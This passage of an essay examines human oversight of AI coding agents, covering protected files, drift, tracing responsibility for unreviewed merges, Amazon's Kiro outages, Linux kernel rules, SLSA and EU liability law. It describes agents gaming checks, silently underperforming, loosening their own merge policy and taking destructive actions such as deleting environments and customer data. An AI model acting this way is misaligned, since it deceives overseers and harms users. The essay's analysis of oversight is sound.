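Path-based approval rules make sure that these changes reach a person. On GitHub, a team lists files or folders and their owners in a file called CODEOWNERS. If the team also turns on the matching protection for the main branch, a pull request that changes a listed file can't merge until one of that file's owners approves it. Anthropic's guide *AI in the PR review loop* calls for this protection in projects that use its reviewer agents. It also has the technical lead write the agents' review policy in a file in the repository, so that file should be protected too.

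Readbetter's rules might look like this:

| What the change touches | What it needs before merging |
|---|---|
| The program's ordinary code | Passing checks and a review by an agent |
| New tests, in an open folder | Passing checks and a review by an agent |
| The core tests and sample newsletters, in a protected folder | Bouschery's approval |
| The format check, thresholds and CI settings | Bouschery's approval |
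| AGENTS.md and the reviewer agents' policy | Bouschery's approval |
| CODEOWNERS itself | Bouschery's approval |

The tests are in two folders because a path rule depends only on which file changed, so it applies the same way whether a test is added or deleted. If changes to any test needed Bouschery's approval, nearly every change would need it, and Bouschery would soon be approving changes without reading them.

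The rules also depend on settings and accounts outside the repository, as KubeStellar's unenforced limit on merges showed. An agent that works under its owner's account may be able to approve changes as the owner, which is why Holloran's agents have their own account. At Anthropic, paddo reports, an agent's approval never counts as a person's, and changes to billing, the automatic updater and the CI files still need a person.

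Path rules can miss a change that defeats a check, because ordinary code can do this without touching the check itself. For example, an agent could make the converter return yesterday's valid e-book whenever today's conversion fails. The format check would pass, and no protected file would have changed. This is another reason to review a sample of the changes that don't need human approval.

The approver also has to know what a rule is for. Lowering the minimum test coverage from 90% to 85% could be a sensible correction or the first of many concessions, and the approver can't tell which from the changed line alone. A team can require a written explanation with every change to a governing file, covering why the old rule existed, what prompted the change, and which recent code changes would have had a different result under the new rule. An agent can find those by running the new rule on the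 past month's pull requests.

### Drift and loss of understanding

Reviewers judge one change at a time, so they can easily miss drift. If an agent adds a function for formatting dates, the changed lines won't show that the program already has four others. The 2025 study by He and colleagues found a lasting 42% rise in complexity after developers adopted Cursor. According to Roy, it also found that each doubling of complexity cut later development speed by about 64.5%. If the same relationship holds for smaller rises, a 42% increase would cut speed by about 40%. Neither the added complexity nor the slowdown would show up as a reversed pull request.

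Automatic measurements can miss slow decline too. Roy's loop raises an alert when a pass rate drops by 5% over ten rounds. A rate that fell by 0.4 percentage points a round would never trigger the alert, because it would lose only four points in ten rounds, but it would lose 40 in 100. To catch this, a team should also compare each version with a fixed one from months earlier. The team can also measure the effect of drift directly by giving the same agent the same small task on the old code and the new. If the task takes longer on the new code or requires edits to twice as many files, the structure has probably got worse, even if every test passes.

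People can also look for drift by reading one part of the program from beginning to end every few weeks. They are more likely to notice the five date functions that way than by approving five separate pull requests.

If an agent does a task less well than it could and doesn't disclose this, the change may contain no fault for a reviewer to find. It may pass every check, and the reviewer has no better version to compare it with. A team can look for such work by giving a few finished tasks to a different model and comparing the results.

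Review also teaches people about the code, which Wang and colleagues describe as the second of its two jobs, after finding faults. InfoQ reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was also true of most large programs before AI, but each part usually had someone who had written it and a colleague who had reviewed it. When an agent writes a part and other agents review it, there may be nobody who knows how it works.

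The loss matters most when the agents can't help, for example when a fault has corrupted customers' data, the agents' repairs are making the damage worse, and a person has to decide what to switch off. The loss also weakens the review of governing files, because a person who no longer knows how the program fails can't judge whether a check is still necessary.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may merge without human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read. A team could list the files that no person has reviewed in the past six months and start with those that handle money or private data. For each file, the team could ask the responsible engineer to predict what happens when a particular step fails, then make that step fail in a test copy. If the prediction is wrong, the engineer needs to spend time with that code before the next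 emergency.

### Why more code has not meant better software

The extra changes have not clearly produced better software, which makes them harder to justify. Robinson, who judged the results of the first half of 2026 disappointing, describes "mountains of dubious code" and doubts that companies got a good return on their AI spending. Figures from a study of one company by He et al. could be read the same way. The company doubled its pull requests, but the study could not measure what the added code was worth. Developers who adopted AI produced about 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 and about 12% more in older ones, though the smaller increase could have been chance. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer to $856 in nine months.

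Robinson mainly blames the environments agents work in. Agents write bugs where they can't observe the result, such as in a connection to another company's service they can't run, or in a database query that is fast on ten test records but slow on ten million real ones. These bugs make people trust the agents less, so they review all the work more closely and can hand over less of it.

If Robinson is right, some of the effort that goes into review would do more good earlier. Readbetter's agents can run the format check, but they can't find out whether Amazon will accept a file until a customer's e-book is on its way. Even a large number of reviewers could approve a change and be wrong about that. With a test account, the agents could check each later change by sending a file to Amazon and reading the reply.

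## Who answers for a change that no person wrote or approved

Suppose Readbetter keeps a copy of every newsletter it converts, and storage is getting expensive, so an agent writes a job that deletes duplicates. The change passes every check and merges at 2 a.m. without anyone reading it. The job treats any two newsletters with the same title as duplicates, so a customer whose sister sends a letter called "News from home" every month loses all but the latest one. Rolling back the change removes the job but doesn't restore the deleted letters.

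The customer wants to know who is responsible. Bouschery needs to know how the change got through, because another could get through the same way. Both have to trace the deleted letters back to a decision that a person made.

### From the deleted letters back to a person

If an outside tool drives the work, the commit names the vendor's bot. From there, an investigator can find the run in the vendor's log, which shows what started the agent and what prompt it received. Perhaps Bouschery typed the prompt "Reduce storage costs. Merge if the tests pass" into the vendor's settings page in the spring. The change then traces back to Bouschery, the operator who asked for the saving and switched on automatic merging.

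Parts of this trail may be missing. The vendor may delete its logs after a month, or its settings page may show only the current prompt. If the vendor changed the model or the harness in the meantime, part of the explanation is in records that Bouschery can't open.

With built-in machinery, an investigator can trace the commit to the merge policy in force that night, because both are in the same history. Suppose one line of the policy lets storage clean-ups merge without human approval, and version control shows that an agent added it in August, after a harmless clean-up had waited three days for Bouschery. If the policy was a protected file, Bouschery must have approved that edit, and the investigator need look no further. If agents could edit it freely, the investigator has to find the rule that let them, and then perhaps the rule before that.

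The search for a responsible person always ends with someone, because somebody set up the repository and gave the agents their access. But the further back the search goes, the less that person decided about the change. A developer who opened the merge policy to agents in January is responsible for that decision. After forty edits by agents, however, the policy contained a rule that deleted the letters, and no person had chosen it. This is another reason to require a person's approval for every change to the merge policy.

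### What the author's name leaves out

Git records an author for every commit, but whoever makes the commit supplies that name as plain text. An agent on Bouschery's laptop will normally commit as Bouschery. A digital signature is harder to fake, but it proves only that someone or something had the key. At KubeStellar, a change from Hive's scanner was merged through Anderson's account, and outsiders can't tell whether Anderson or the scanner was using it.

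An agent should therefore have its own account, as Holloran's agents do. The team can then withdraw the agent's access without locking anyone out.

A separate account still doesn't show which version of the agent was using it. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a way to tie an agent's identity to its source code. When the CI service builds the agent, it obtains a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes and uses it to sign the agent's "card", a file that describes the agent, together with the repository, the commit and the build process that produced it. The service records the signature in a public log that nobody can rewrite, and deletes the signing key so that it can't be stolen later. An investigator could use the log to find out which code produced the agent, but not what the agent was asked to do on a particular night.

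Even an accurate author name is of little use when agents write everything. If `readbetter-agent` writes all 50 of a day's changes, the author field doesn't distinguish them.

### A record for each merge

A fuller record would let Bouschery trace the deletion job in minutes. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry for the deletion job |
|---|---|
| Change | Commit 7c41e9, merged 14 October 2026 at 02:06 |
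| Identity | `readbetter-agent`, which can propose changes but not approve them |
| Model and harness | The supplier's full model identifier, dated 18 September; harness version 3.8 |
| Trigger | Nightly storage report: costs up 12% in a week |
| Instructions | The full prompt, plus AGENTS.md and the storage guide as of commit 19d0b2 |
| Governing files in force | Merge policy, test settings and CODEOWNERS as of commit 19d0b2 |
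| Checks | 214 of 214 tests passed; format check passed; reviewer agent found nothing; no check skipped |
| Human approval of this change | None |
| Rule that allowed the merge | Merge policy, line 12: storage clean-ups may merge without human approval |
| Person responsible for that rule | Bouschery, who approved line 12 on 20 August |

The last two rows matter most when nobody approved the change itself. Bouschery can use them to trace the change to line 12, which should never have covered deleting customers' data. Bouschery can then find and check every other change that merged under line 12. The row on checks shows that all the tests ran and passed, so none can have included two different letters with the same title.

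The system that performs the merge, not the agent, should write the record when the merge happens and store it where the agent can't edit it.

Built-in development makes some of this record-keeping easier. One commit identifier specifies the exact text of every instruction and rule in the repository, whereas the team has to copy a prompt from an outside service in full. In both arrangements, the records may not identify the exact model used, because a supplier may alter a rented model without changing its identifier. Prompts can contain customers' data, so a team may need to restrict who can read the records.

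Developers are starting to build such records. TODO Group (2026), a network for people who manage companies' open-source work, describes a demonstration that signs a record of how each piece of software was made. The demonstration also blocks a merge until a set number of people have approved it, and saves their approvals as evidence. It keeps the agent's instructions in a versioned file, and the records stay with the code if the project moves to another host.

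### Amazon's disputed outages

Two disputes at Amazon show how hard it is for outsiders to assign responsibility without such a record. In December 2025, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on (*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*). Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, gave them the same permissions, and did not require anyone else to approve these changes (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). A senior employee quoted by The Stack called this outage and a second one "small but entirely foreseeable".

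Amazon blamed "user error", a role with the wrong permissions, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Amazon also told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

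The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, an engineer had more access than was safe and the agent could use it. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same things. But an agent chooses its own steps, and a person might have hesitated before deleting them. Outsiders can't tell whether the engineer expected the deletion, because Amazon hasn't published a log of the run. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, but it didn't specify in its statement whether the rule applies to people, agents or both.

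The second dispute followed several outages of Amazon's shopping site within a week in March 2026. One blocked checkout and account access for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Decoder reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted change.

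Amazon denies introducing any such requirement. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

If Amazon's account is right, a sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have applied to this incident, because the AI gave advice but wrote no code. Any commit would have named a person. The mistake traces back through that person to a wiki page that no one had kept up to date. Someone responsible for maintaining the page might have prevented the outage, whether a person or an AI wrote the change.

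### Linux requires a signature

The Linux kernel project holds the person who submits a change responsible for it. Each contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit it. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, forbids agents to add that line and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An agent that finds a bug should write and test a fix, but it must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself.

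These rules therefore require a person to vouch for every change that enters Linux. A system that merged its own changes without a person vouching for them would break the rules, even if its tests were very good.

The kernel project has been less successful at recording the use of AI. Early in 2026, the Linux kernel documentation called for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and the model version. By July, some developers wanted to shorten this to "LLM" because they thought naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags. In an earlier exchange quoted by Stoakes (2026), the maintainer Vlastimil Babka wrote that the rule was impossible to enforce because people could deny having used AI.

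In October the kernel's maintainers decided to drop the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 recent commits carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. By November the documentation no longer included the section on the tag.

Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change in policy. A separate document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, still tells contributors to disclose which tools they used, what prompts they gave and which parts of their submission the tools produced. Maintainers may ask for extra testing or reject the work outright. But much of what contributors disclose will now go in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of changes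 and isn't part of the code's history.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that nobody will be able to tell whether AI-written code caused a defect. The old tag couldn't have settled that either, since a missing tag proved nothing. LPAR's copyright objection is stronger, because the US Copyright Office expects applicants to claim only the parts of a work that people wrote, which is difficult if nobody recorded which parts those were. But LPAR's claim that Linux's licence will become unenforceable goes too far, because people wrote most of the kernel long before these tools existed.

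A signature on a change shows whom to ask about it, but doesn't guarantee that the signer has caught every fault. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, recently had Claude Code write the code and tests for a faster way of reading files. He directed the work and ran the speed measurements. Other people then reviewed the change and found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. Because Torvalds had signed the change, they knew to ask him about it.

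Two other projects have stricter rules, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Gentoo, a version of Linux, bans AI-generated contributions. NetBSD, a separate operating system, presumes that AI-generated code is "tainted", meaning that its copyright status is in doubt, and nobody may commit it without written approval from the project's core group. NetBSD's rule has the same weakness as the Linux tag, because a maintainer who receives AI-written code from someone who denies using AI cannot reliably prove otherwise.

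### Two people, or a robot that no one controls alone

Security standards rely on separation of duties, the principle that nobody should be able to both make and approve a sensitive change. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that applies this principle to code. Its *Source* specification sets four levels. At Level 2, the platform that hosts the code must issue a tamper-resistant record of when each new version appeared, who made it and which controls applied. At Level 4, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch, and their approval counts only if it is for the final version of the change.

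SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so two people have to review a change that an agent submits under its own account. If an engineer submits the same change under their own name, only one other person has to review it. This gives engineers a reason to pass off an agent's work as theirs, which would make the record of who wrote the change wrong.

An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, from review by two people and let it merge changes that nobody approved, as long as no one can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. A coding agent that can rewrite its own program and merge the result clearly fails this condition. Ouroboros in pro mode is harder to classify. A panel has to agree to each change, but the panel consists of AI models, and the agent's own repository holds the logic that runs them.

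The definition suits a bot with fixed behaviour better than a language model. A stranger who posts a cleverly worded bug report may influence what an agent does without touching its codebase. An organisation that uses the exception for a coding agent should therefore limit it to narrow kinds of change, protect the agent's instructions, and restrict what the agent reads.

Under SLSA, a team that turns off a required control, even briefly, can claim the protection again only from a new starting version. This helps someone who later traces a harmful change see whether it arrived during the gap. But each platform chooses the format of its record, so it could comply without recording the model, the prompt or the owner of the merge rule.

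### What European law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It places most of its duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The manufacturer keeps those duties even when an agent wrote the code.

Under Article 71, *Entry into force and application*, the duty to report security problems has applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties will apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A team could easily spend the first day working out which agent changed what, and under which rule.

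The Act requires the manufacturer to assess risks, test and review the product's security regularly, and fix vulnerabilities without delay, but it doesn't require a person to approve each change. The manufacturer must supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years, and where feasible it must release them separately from new features. Separating them is harder when an agent fixes a security flaw and adds a feature in the same change.

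An update that affects whether the product meets the security requirements, or that changes its intended purpose, may count as a "substantial modification". If it does, the manufacturer has to assess the product again. A codebase that merges its own changes therefore needs a step that detects such modifications and holds them for a person to review.

The Act mostly doesn't cover online services that aren't part of a product, so it may not cover Readbetter. It would cover a program that people install, such as Mailspring, if its maker supplied it commercially.

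A different law, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), governs compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after that date. Its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, count software developers and providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

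Under the directive, an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The claim therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone approved the change, and a careful approval would not be a defence.

Manufacturers can often avoid liability by showing that a product had no defect when they first sold it. The directive removes that defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the update was within the manufacturer's control. Control includes consenting to changes that someone else makes. An update that a company's own agent merged under the company's own policy would almost certainly count as within its control.

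The customer who lost the letters might still get little compensation. The directive covers the destruction of private data, but the main loss is sentimental, and whether the customer can be compensated for that depends on national law. If the agent had instead sent the letters to a stranger, the directive wouldn't cover the breach of privacy alone, and the customer would have to rely on data protection law.

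Good records can help a company defend itself. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that kept no record of the prompt, the checks or the rules in force would struggle to rebut that presumption.

The AI vendor's liability is less certain. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the product. A coding agent that works on a program from outside looks more like a factory tool than a part of the product, although a claimant could argue that the code it wrote is a component. An agent that ships inside the program, as SELF does in Mailspring, is much easier to call a component, which could expose its supplier to more claims.

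### A person for each merge, an owner for each rule, or a liable company

Requiring a named person to sign for every merge makes it clear who is responsible. This works for Linux, where maintainers can turn work away when they have too much, but it works badly where agents merge more than anyone can read. When a change causes harm there, the company can blame the signer and keep the policy that produced so many merges.

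Giving each rule an owner suits built-in development better, because one decision about a rule can admit hundreds of changes. Bouschery can't read every storage clean-up, but could spend an hour deciding what line 12 should cover. The owner needs the power to change or suspend the rule, since otherwise they would take the blame for it without being able to fix it. Rules also outlast the people who approved them, so a team can give each one an expiry date. After that date, a person has to approve each change the rule would have admitted, until somebody takes over the rule.

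Even when every rule has an owner, two sensible rules with different owners can combine badly, for example if one lets clean-ups merge without anyone reading them and another lets agents choose the test data. One person should therefore be responsible for the whole change loop and have the authority to stop it.

Making the company liable helps the injured customer most, because the customer doesn't have to find out which rule failed or who owned it. It also gives the company a reason to fix its rules. But a court case may end years after the event, and it won't help the engineers find the line they need to change now.

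Holding the AI vendor liable makes sense for what only the vendor controls, such as an unannounced model change or a harness that fails to enforce a spending limit, but it makes less sense for a merge policy the vendor never saw. In outside-driven development the vendor controls more of the change loop, so the customer's contract should cover points such as how long the vendor keeps its logs, whether it gives notice of model changes, and who pays if the service doesn't follow its own settings.

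These positions are compatible, and a team needs some of each. The company should answer to anyone its software harms, whoever or whatever wrote the change. Within the company, every rule that lets changes merge should have an owner, and a named person should approve any change that alters one of those rules or does something that nobody can undo. The deletion job would then have needed Bouschery's approval, because it destroyed letters that Readbetter could not replace.
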